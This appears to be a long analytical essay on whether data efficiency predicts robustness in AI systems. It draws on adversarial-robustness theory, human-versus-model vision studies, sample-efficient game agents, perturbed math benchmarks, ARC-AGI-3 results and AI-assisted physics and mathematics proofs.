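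AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of active players on StarCraft II's European server. They played under anonymous accounts, so few opponents could have studied one agent and returned with a plan, as Pelrine did against KataGo. DeepMind also did not release the final agents, so outside researchers could not train an adversary against them.

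## Does learning from less data make a system more robust?

Among both learners that need little data and learners that need a lot, some cope with unfamiliar situations and others fail. This casts doubt on the argument from the experience gap, in which needing a lot of data is taken as a sign of fragility. For that inference to be reliable, learners that need little data would usually have to cope better with unfamiliar situations than those that need a lot, which would usually have to fail.

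| | Copes with unfamiliar situations | Fails in unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|
| Needs little data | Young children recognizing distorted pictures | People who learned one method for Luchins's water-jug puzzles |
| Needs a lot of data | Image-recognition models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures | Atari agents trained for 926 hours |

Luchins's participants learned their method from only five puzzles, and most of them then failed a puzzle that needed a different method. Speed of learning also doesn't determine robustness against a hostile opponent. KataGo and the poker program Cepheus both took enormous amounts of computation to train, but only KataGo is easy to beat for someone who knows its weakness.

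A few examples can't rule out a general tendency, but the best-known theoretical result on the question is a reason to expect the opposite tendency.

### Why robustness can take more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a classification problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each example is a list x of d numbers, such as the brightness of d points in a picture, and belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. A hidden pattern θ distinguishes the classes:

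x = y·θ + noise.

The entries of θ are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each number has standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). In a large image, the noise can therefore drown out the pattern at any single point.

The learner multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results to get an estimate w of the pattern. It then classifies a new example by the sign of the score

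w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

A single training example is enough to classify 99% of new examples correctly, because the pattern adds up over all d numbers while the noise mostly cancels out.

Now suppose an adversary can change every number in a new example by up to ε. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, ignoring constant factors, ε²√d training examples are enough to get 99% right despite the adversary, and that with fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, no learning method can do noticeably better than guessing.

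In one example, a picture has a million pixels, the pattern's entries are all +1 or −1, the noise is 16, and an adversary can change each pixel by at most ε = ¼. The adversary does best by pushing each pixel against the sign of the matching entry of w, which lowers the score by ¼ of the sum of the absolute values of w's entries.

| | One training example | 16 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of an entry of w | 12.8 | 3.3 |
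| Score produced by the pattern | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Random variation in the score (standard deviation) | 260,000 | 66,000 |
| Most that the adversary can subtract | 3,200,000 | 820,000 |
| Accuracy without the adversary | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Accuracy with the adversary | almost 0% | over 99% |

With one example, w is mostly that example's noise, which the adversary exploits. Averaging 16 examples reduces the noise in w from 16 to 4. Each of the adversary's changes is only 1/64 the size of the noise in the picture, but a million of them in harmful directions add up. If the picture had 100 times as many points and σ grew in proportion to d^(1/4), one example would still be enough without an adversary, but ε²√d would be ten times as large.

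In this problem, a learner trained on just enough data for good average performance is fragile, and more data makes it robust. So a system's need for a lot of data can come from what robustness requires, rather than from a lack of robustness. But the extra data has to address the weakness. Every example in this problem improves the whole of w, whereas most of KataGo's self-play games contained nothing that could correct its evaluation of rings.

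The lower bound applies even if all new examples shift by the same small amount, which is a simple kind of distribution shift. It therefore doesn't depend on an opponent who reacts to each example.

Schmidt and colleagues found a similar difference with real images. They trained networks on varying shares of a collection of over 600,000 pictures of house numbers. As the training data grew, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did. They also trained a network against an adversary on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of everyday photographs, until it resisted attacks on nearly all its training images. This resistance mostly failed to generalize to new images, of which the network classified about 87% correctly without an attack but only 47% under attack.

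### When prior knowledge replaces data

The lower bound applies to a learner that must work for almost any pattern θ. A learner with a suitable inductive bias may need much less data, as a second problem in the same paper shows.

In that problem, every number is +1 or −1, as in a picture with only black and white pixels. Each number matches the pattern for its class slightly more often than chance. As before, one example is enough for good average performance, but a learner that uses only weighted sums needs many more to resist an adversary. If the learner first rounds every number to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, it needs only one example to be robust against any change smaller than 1. For example, if the adversary changes −1 to −0.3, rounding changes it back.

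The rounding step builds in the assumption that real pictures contain only black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a similar step to networks that read handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, the networks needed far fewer examples to resist attacks. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs don't fit the assumption.

We therefore can't use the theorem to work out how much data a person needs. People may start with assumptions that suit the real world. This suggests a better version of the argument from the experience gap, in which a good inductive bias could let a learner need less data and also make it robust, without the first causing the second. But a bias could also speed up learning on the training task and mislead the learner elsewhere.

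### Children and image-recognition models

Researchers can compare human and machine vision directly by showing people and models the same distorted pictures. They usually call accuracy on these pictures "robustness", but they do not choose the distortions to defeat a particular model, so the tests measure generalization under distribution shift rather than worst-case performance.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and blurred and noisy photographs. Both classified each image into one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair and airplane. Standard models trained on about 1.3 million photographs did much worse than people. Training on more images helped more than any other change. Models trained on 14 million to 940 million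 images came close to human accuracy, and the best models exceeded it on most of the sets. The people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so they might have done better with more time.

These models belong in the table as needing a lot of data and coping well with unfamiliar pictures, though it isn't clear how unfamiliar the pictures were. A collection of 940 million images probably includes many sketches and blurry photographs, so some of the improvement may come from wider coverage.

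The models' mistakes also differed from people's. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where agreement means that a person and a model both get a picture right or both get it wrong. If each gets 80% right and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. Even models that were as accurate as people agreed with them much less than people agreed with each other, so they probably relied on different cues. Larger training sets narrowed this difference on some sets of images but not on others.

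Training for one kind of robustness can evidently harm another. Five of the models had been trained against an adversary that made tiny changes to their images. The stronger this training was, the worse they performed on randomly distorted images, and rotating an image by 90 degrees lowered their accuracy by 50%.

Geirhos and colleagues' results don't show whether robust vision requires so much data. To investigate this, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 (*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, 2022). If people become robust by seeing many pictures, young children should lose much more accuracy than adults when a picture is distorted.

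In one experiment, researchers changed up to 35% of each picture's pixels to black or white. This reduced accuracy by about the same proportion in children aged four to six as in adults. A second type of distortion gave nearly the same result, and the youngest children did better on distorted pictures than models trained on 1.3 million photographs. The children made more mistakes than adults even on clear pictures, partly because they did not know some categories well. For example, they recognized only 36% of clear pictures of clocks, compared with 97% for adults. Only three adults took part in each experiment, so comparisons between age groups of children are more reliable than comparisons with adults.

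Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a child has seen. Their highest estimate, which counts every movement of the eyes to a new point as a new image, is 779 million images for the group aged 13 to 15. The one model that was about as robust as this group had processed 7.2 billion, nine times as many. If we count one new image per second, the ratio rises to between 24 and 32.

The size of children's advantage depends on how we count images. One model trained on 14 million different images was about as robust as a child of six or seven, who by one count had seen about as many different images. But the model had processed each image many times, and if we count every repetition, the child learned from fewer images. A child also sees objects move and turn, which may teach more than the same number of separate photographs.

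The children's inductive bias toward shape may explain part of their advantage. When a picture combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, the youngest group chose the shape in 88% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Most models relied much more on texture, which noise easily destroys. But a preference for shape isn't enough by itself, since the adversarially trained models in Geirhos and colleagues' study also strongly preferred shape and performed poorly on noisy images.

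### Learning Atari games in two hours

The Atari agents that failed on easier games had trained for hundreds of hours. Other agents now learn from about as much play as a human tester gets. The standard test, as *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes it, covers 26 games and allows 100,000 decisions in each, or 1.85 hours of play. Researchers convert each score to a common scale:

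normalized score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play).

A score of 1 therefore means human level. DQN, which trained for 500 times as long, has a median of 0.959 on these games.

According to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), EfficientZero was the first agent whose mean and median scores both exceeded human level with two hours of play. It learns to predict how a game will develop and searches through possible moves, much as AlphaGo Zero does. Its median score was 1.16 and its mean was 1.90, where 1 is human level, but it beat people in only 14 of the 26 games.

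Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, reached a similar level with an agent called BBF, which does not plan ahead. Its interquartile mean score, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was above 1. BBF uses a larger network than earlier agents of its type and learns from the same moments of play repeatedly. It adjusts its network eight times per decision, 32 times as often as DQN, which does so once every four decisions. Because this much reuse can make a network fit its early experience too closely, Schwarzer and colleagues regularly reset the network's last layers and moved the earlier ones halfway towards random values. The Decoder reports that on a wider set of 55 games, BBF roughly matched systems trained on 500 times as much data.

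Progress since then has been more modest. In *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), a single model for all the games scored 1.10, slightly below the 1.14 its developers measured for STORM, an older agent. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox combined five copies of BBF by averaging their estimates of how good each action is, which raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96. Both figures are below BBF's best because the researchers used only two adjustments per decision to save computation.

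All these scores come from the original games. Blüml and colleagues did not test any agent trained this briefly, so we can't infer from their results how BBF would do on altered games.

There is no strong reason to expect BBF to do better. An agent could learn faster just by finding a shortcut sooner, such as watching the opponent's paddle in Pong. Agents that learn a predictive model of a game can also be fragile. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the screen image that lowered the scores of several such agents, including IRIS, which was designed to learn from little data.

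Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, did test a fast learner on altered games. Their agent watches less than a minute of play, and a language model then writes hundreds of small programs, each stating one rule, such as that touching a skull kills the player. The agent combines their predictions of what will happen next:

p(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ · p₂^θ₂ · p₃^θ₃ · …

Here p₁ is the first program's prediction and θ₁ is its weight. Training raises the weights of rules that fit the recorded play and discards rules whose weights fall close to zero. The agent then plans with the remaining rules.

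The researchers added two balls and two opponents to Pong. They also rearranged the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must reach a key, and added enemies and ladders.

| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
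| PoE-World, at most 3,000 steps | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |

PoE-World's scores hardly changed, while PPO's fell by almost 16 points in Pong even after further training on the altered version. A rule about skulls still applies when the skulls are somewhere else. But PoE-World was not very skilled in either version. It lost at Pong by a wide margin, and it reached the key in only five of nine attempts in the original room and four of nine in the altered one.

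PoE-World also had a large head start. It received a list of objects instead of an image, and the language model that wrote its rules had trained on a vast amount of text. If that text counts as experience, PoE-World isn't sample-efficient. People, too, bring years of other experience to a new game.

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that has no language model and starts with general assumptions about objects, for example that they move along smooth paths and affect each other mainly when they are close. It learned simple games in 10,000 steps and continued to play well when the researchers changed features of the games. However, it kept learning during those changes, and the researchers had designed the games around simple moving objects. Both agents fit the theory's prediction that the right prior knowledge can reduce the need for data and improve robustness at the same time.

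### Child-sized amounts of text

Since 2023, language researchers have held the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition to train models on roughly as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, which has two standard tracks, allowing 10 million and 100 million words, and a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

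The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks learned by filling in hidden words, and its developers had it change which words to hide during training. Other strong entries combined this with the more usual method of predicting the next word. BLiMP, a standard test in the competition, contains pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. BLiMP scores measure average performance on prepared examples, so a high score would not show that a model is hard to mislead.

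The competition limits data much more strictly than computation. A model may go through its text ten times, and developers may use as much computation as they like, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. A model in the larger track can therefore process a billion words in total by going through the same 100 million words ten times.

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is easy to confuse with compute efficiency, which is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of computation. Feigenbaum and colleagues improved data efficiency while reducing compute efficiency. Their five copies of BBF got higher scores from the same two hours of play, but training took about eight times as much computation. Extra computation does not always help, since a single BBF network of about the same total size took 14 times as much and scored only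 0.72.

Compute efficiency can also improve while data efficiency gets worse. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of words it processes. Suppose a new method reaches the same ability with a model half the size but needs 50% more text. Training then takes 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% as much computation as before.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that, as algorithms improve, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to about a sixth each year. The estimate is only for computation, so it doesn't forecast how much text models will need. If the amount of text did fall at the same rate, a model that now needs 270,000 times as many words as a child would need no more than a child in about seven years.

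## Does the argument apply to language models?

Language models train on far more text than a child hears, so the argument from the experience gap could apply to them as well as to game programs. Sutskever illustrated the argument in his November 2025 interview with Patel by comparing two students of competitive programming, in which people race to write short programs that solve set problems. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the 100-hour student would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the 10,000-hour student, "but even more", because developers collect every programming problem they can find and generate variations on them.

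Sutskever was trying to explain why models that do well on hard tests still make strange mistakes in ordinary work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user points out the second. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pre-training, for which developers use nearly all the text they can get. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Developers have to choose those tasks, and Sutskever thinks they take ideas, perhaps unintentionally, from the tests on which they want their next model to do well. If skill at those tasks carries over poorly to other work, the model will be less useful than its test scores suggest.

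Patel replied that developers could widen the range of training tasks. If winning programming contests doesn't teach a model good judgement about large programs, they can add tasks that do. Companies already do some of this, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes "targeted training" for professional work. But a wider range doesn't help with tasks that developers failed to foresee, which is where Chollet's broad generalization begins. Patel also mentioned a more ambitious alternative, which is to train models so that learning one task improves their performance on others.

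We expect more of the 100-hour student because learning so quickly is a sign of unusual ability. Someone with the same ability who practised for 10,000 hours would presumably do at least as well, so the analogy doesn't show that long practice makes anyone narrow. When Patel asked what corresponds to the 100-hour student's earlier preparation, Sutskever said that such people have "it", which is a name for the ability and doesn't explain it.

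Patel then suggested that pre-training might already supply the 10,000 hours, because the text includes practice at most things somewhere. Sutskever answered that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on that text. When a model makes a mistake, it could be because the text happened to cover that case poorly. There is some evidence that pre-training does carry over to new skills, since general progress reduced the data that models needed to learn a withheld skill such as chess.

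### Problems with changed numbers or wording

A model's score on familiar problems can't show which student it resembles. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school math problems of some type with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to reason through several steps to solve the next problem, while the second may only have to complete a pattern, which the paper likens to "muscle memory". Researchers try to distinguish reasoning from pattern completion by altering problems so that a memorized answer no longer works.

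*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) summarizes an early result from Mirzadeh and colleagues. They added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and language models' accuracy fell by up to 65%. They concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

*VAR-MATH* (2025) describes a test that changes the numbers in competition problems. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the small model Qwen2.5-MATH-7B scored 10.8% on the originals and 7.9% on the altered versions. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a model of the same size with extra training in reasoning, scored 41.5% and 39.0%. When models got credit only for solving every version of a problem, their scores fell to 3.2% and 23.9%, respectively.

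The stricter rule exaggerates the role of memorization. Suppose a model has memorized nothing and solves each version of every problem with probability p. If there are k versions and its errors are independent, its strict score is

p^k.

With p = 0.8 and five versions, the strict score is 33%, even though the model is equally good at all five. The drop under the looser rule is therefore better evidence of memorization, and for Skywork that drop was only 6% of the original score.

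Rewording can also make a problem easier. *RePro* (2026) reports that some models improved on problems that researchers had rewritten and checked, often because the new wording was clearer. But the very small model Qwen2-1.5B lost 21 percentage points on the easiest of these problems.

Another approach is to test models on competitions held after their release. *MathArena* (2025) reports that many models did better on the 2024 AIME than expected, often by 10% to 20%, which suggests that its problems were in their training data. Old scores were therefore somewhat inflated, but a model that scores a fifth lower on new problems still solves four-fifths as many as before.

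More recent models can still be misled. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a misleading detail in graduate economics problems lowered models' accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Accuracy fell as much for models that reason before answering as for those that don't, but the reasoning models wavered between answers while the others settled on a single wrong one. If anything, the models rated the misleading versions as slightly easier.

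*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a failure that closely resembles the Einstellung effect. When a condition in a familiar problem had been changed, models sometimes dismissed the change as a typo and solved the version they knew. Expert accountants made a similar mistake with a new tax law. Red herrings and old habits mislead people too, so a drop in a model's score is evidence of a weakness specific to models only if people's scores drop less on the same problems.

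### Games that a model has never seen

An unfamiliar game is a harder test than an altered mathematics problem, because the player has to discover what the task is. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that AI still does badly at this. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their claim that giving a language model a new game results in "almost certain failure".

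NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarizes their explanation. Language models learn mainly from text and see few records of what players did in particular game situations. When models do beat well-known video games, engineers have often built special software that interprets the game, manages the model's memory and carries out its moves. Togelius had already tested models on a benchmark he helped build. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark lets researchers create new games quickly, so that models can't simply train on a fixed set. Togelius said in NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* that all the models failed.

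Models also make mistakes in well-known games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that most of the smaller models tested made between four and twelve mistakes per 100 moves at tic-tac-toe and Nim. Three stronger models played Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid to get four in a row. Each won every game against an opponent that moved at random, but none of its ten games against a tree-search program. They lost after about ten moves of their own, although a perfect player would have lasted at least 20. The models' training text must contain a great deal about these games, but reading about them is different from practising them.

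Togelius and colleagues propose testing whether a system can learn to play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on them, in about the time a person needs. They acknowledge that good games suit human intuition and common sense, so the test favours people. It would still show whether a system can learn what people find easy to learn.

### The rapid rise of scores on ARC-AGI-3

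ARC-AGI-3 tests a simpler form of the same ability. It comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, and consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula as

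level score = (h / a)²,

where a is the player's number of actions and h is a human baseline. A player that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking between actions is free.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how 458 members of the public provided the baseline. They came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize first took h from the second-best person on each level, but one lucky choice could distort that number, so it now uses the median. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level lowers a good player's overall score less.

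ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. But in the 25 games with public results, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) solved the whole game. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, while only two of 14 solved one of the hardest. The baseline is also higher than a typical player's performance, because the median for each level includes only people who completed it.

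In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. These scores fitted Togelius and colleagues' claim well but are out of date. The table shows some recent scores from ARC Prize's *Results*. In the puzzles of the two older tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

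| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |

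The best models no longer fail at unseen games of this kind. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games.

The lower half of the table supports the coverage explanation, at least for those models. Inkling 2 Small solves nearly all ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, yet scores 2.6% when it has to explore. Its skill at finding rules in coloured grids evidently did not carry over well to games. The squared formula makes the difference look larger, because a model that finished every level but took five times as many actions as the baseline would score only 4%.

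The leading models' rapid improvement is harder to explain. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed this to better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and so could have trained it on similar puzzles. Such training would be the mechanism Sutskever described, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it happened.

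Guanghan Ning, who runs a private collection of puzzle games called Witness, found evidence for the argument. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an exception, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by far less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested. His results are consistent with a mixture of general progress and practice on a particular type of puzzle.

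Scores near 100% in November therefore don't show how the same models would do in an entirely different type of game. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The scores are also averages over games that nobody designed to defeat a particular model, so they are about as weak a guide to worst-case performance as KataGo's results in ordinary tournaments.

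### New results in physics and mathematics

Research problems provide the best evidence against the idea that models only repeat what they have seen. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 calculations in theoretical physics whose answers, as far as the researchers knew, were not publicly available. A world expert in the right specialty could do a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could use the web and write programs, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The researchers first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

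The collection is also a demanding test on altered problems, because contributors often changed a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem required a result in four dimensions where the published paper had worked in five. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the published formulas without adapting them. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a related paper it had found instead of the data specified in the problem. It did not make this mistake without web access. We would expect these errors from a system that relies on familiar cases, but Astra made neither. Astra missed only one problem, which required finding an equation that produces a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

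Astra still solved 46 problems without the web, including some with notation that a person would have to look up. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorized much of the physics literature. Astra therefore benefited from very wide coverage, but it had memorized methods and formulas, which it had to adapt correctly to get the new answers. The score is somewhat uncertain because each model attempted the set only once, and some contributors had used AI tools on their solutions, which could have leaked an answer.

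Mathematics provides more striking examples. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

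Stored answers can't explain this, because no text contained a proof. Stored techniques could explain part of it, because a system can combine them the way chess players combine familiar chunks to handle new positions. But the system also has to choose the right combination. If a proof had only ten steps and each used one of 1,000 known techniques, there would be 10^30 possible sequences. Ten thousand agents each trying a million sequences a second would need about three trillion years to try them all. A system that finds a proof must therefore be able to judge which approaches are promising, even on a problem nobody has solved.

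### Why a proof is not evidence of robustness

A successful proof shows the best that a system can do, whereas robustness concerns the worst. Alpöge and Claude's proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With such a check, researchers can run many attempts, discard the failures and publish the one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

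1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.001), it has a 99.995% chance of solving it at least once in 10,000 independent attempts (n = 10,000). With a reliable way to check which attempts are correct, it can therefore solve the problem almost every time.

AI agents can realistically make many attempts at a problem. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. That is up to a century of work for a single agent. The attempts were probably not independent, so the formula gives only a rough idea of the advantage.

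KataGo was vulnerable to the cyclic attack because it had to rely on its own mistaken judgement and could not take a move back. Language models are in the same situation when they give advice or control equipment without a reliable check.

New proofs are strong evidence of generalization but weak evidence of robustness, for people as well as AI systems. Mathematicians, like AI systems, throw away most of their attempts, and a great theorem doesn't show that its author never makes careless mistakes.

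### Learning within a prompt

A language model can also learn from its prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. The prompt may contain instructions, examples of a new task, or a record of what the model has tried so far. The model can improve as this record grows, although its weights stay the same. It therefore has a vast amount of experience from training and a small amount from the current task.

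ARC-AGI-3 shows that a strong model may need little of the second kind. In its notes on one game, Astra recorded the lengths of several mechanisms, the coordinates of the buttons that controlled them and an ordered plan for changing them. In a separate test where it could run programs, it wrote software for a maze game, first to find routes, then to handle combat, and finally to predict the guards' patrols. It checked these predictions against what happened. EMPA learned simple video games in a similar way.

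How well a model learns like this depends on how much of its earlier reasoning it keeps. On ARC Prize's standard setup, where Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write, it scored at most 62.7%. With OpenAI's method, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long records, it reached 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model reached 38.3% with similar settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. People in the study also remembered what they had been thinking, so the setup that preserves reasoning is probably the fairer comparison with them.

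Weaker models can learn the wrong lesson from a prompt. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) discusses what happens when the prompt includes an action that failed, together with a message saying so. The measure is

G = log P(action without the record) − log P(action with the record),

where P is the probability that the model repeats the failed action. Useful feedback makes G positive. In earlier experiments on small models that called software tools or repaired programs, G was negative for every model trained to follow instructions. If G is −0.7, the model is about twice as likely to repeat the mistake as it would be without the feedback. The main cause was that the prompt now contained the text of the failed action, which made the model more likely to produce it again.

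The kind of model experience we should compare with a human expert's practice depends on what we want to explain, because language models and people both have more than one kind of experience.

| Purpose of the experience | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| General background | Childhood, schooling and whatever evolution supplied | Most of pre-training |
| Skill in one field | Thousands of hours of practice | Text and training tasks from that field |
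| Adapting to a new task | The first minutes or hours of trying it | Examples and feedback in the prompt |

An expert's 10,000 hours belong in the middle row, so we should compare them with a model's training. Both cause lasting changes, whereas a model usually loses what it has learned from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it. A fair comparison would include only the training that concerns the expert's field, but nobody knows how to separate that from the rest. Sutskever thinks a 15-year-old has learned from a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply.

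When a person and a model both meet a new task, the right comparison is between the person's experience of the task and what the model sees in its prompt. By this measure, the experience gap can disappear or even reverse, since Astra needed about half as many actions as people did in ARC-AGI-3. People might regain the advantage if we counted imagined moves as experience, as in the comparison of Lee Sedol with AlphaGo Zero, because Astra can reason at length before each action.

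Rapid learning from a prompt looks like the 100-hour student's talent, but it could also come from 10,000 hours of practice on similar tasks. On a task unlike anything in training, a model with a general ability to learn should still need only a few examples, while one that relies on practice with similar tasks should need many more or fail. Opus 5 had trouble with an unfamiliar mixture of rules in Witness, which is a small piece of evidence for the second explanation, though its developer has since replaced that model.

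### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A proof or a computer program is easy to check automatically, but it is much harder to check whether a research question is worth asking or a business plan is wise.

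Chandra and colleagues see the same difference in physics. A physicist has to find a worthwhile question and turn it into a calculation before there is anything to solve. In the researchers' experience, current agents pay too much attention to uninteresting details when proposing problems, and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. The researchers could not measure these weaknesses and accept that others may have had different experiences.

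The chasm between models' performance on checkable and open-ended tasks mostly fits the reading in which skill depends on coverage. If a computer can check the answers, developers can give a model almost unlimited practice, much as self-play does in Go. Togelius and colleagues make this point about programming, which they compare to a game with clear rules, definite goals and immediate feedback. If skills learned on checkable tasks carried over fully to open-ended ones, performance on both should rise together. A growing difference suggests that much of the benefit is limited to tasks similar to those the models practised. Coverage here means coverage of kinds of task and methods, since coverage of individual answers can't explain the new proofs.

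However, a slow learner with real understanding would also be best at what it had practised most. Checks also help after training, because users can discard failed attempts, so a model would do somewhat better on tasks that can be checked even if it understood other tasks equally well. The physics results suggest that this help after training is only part of the explanation. Astra solved 98% of the problems even though nobody told it whether an answer was right or let it choose the best of several graded attempts, although it could test its own work with programs.
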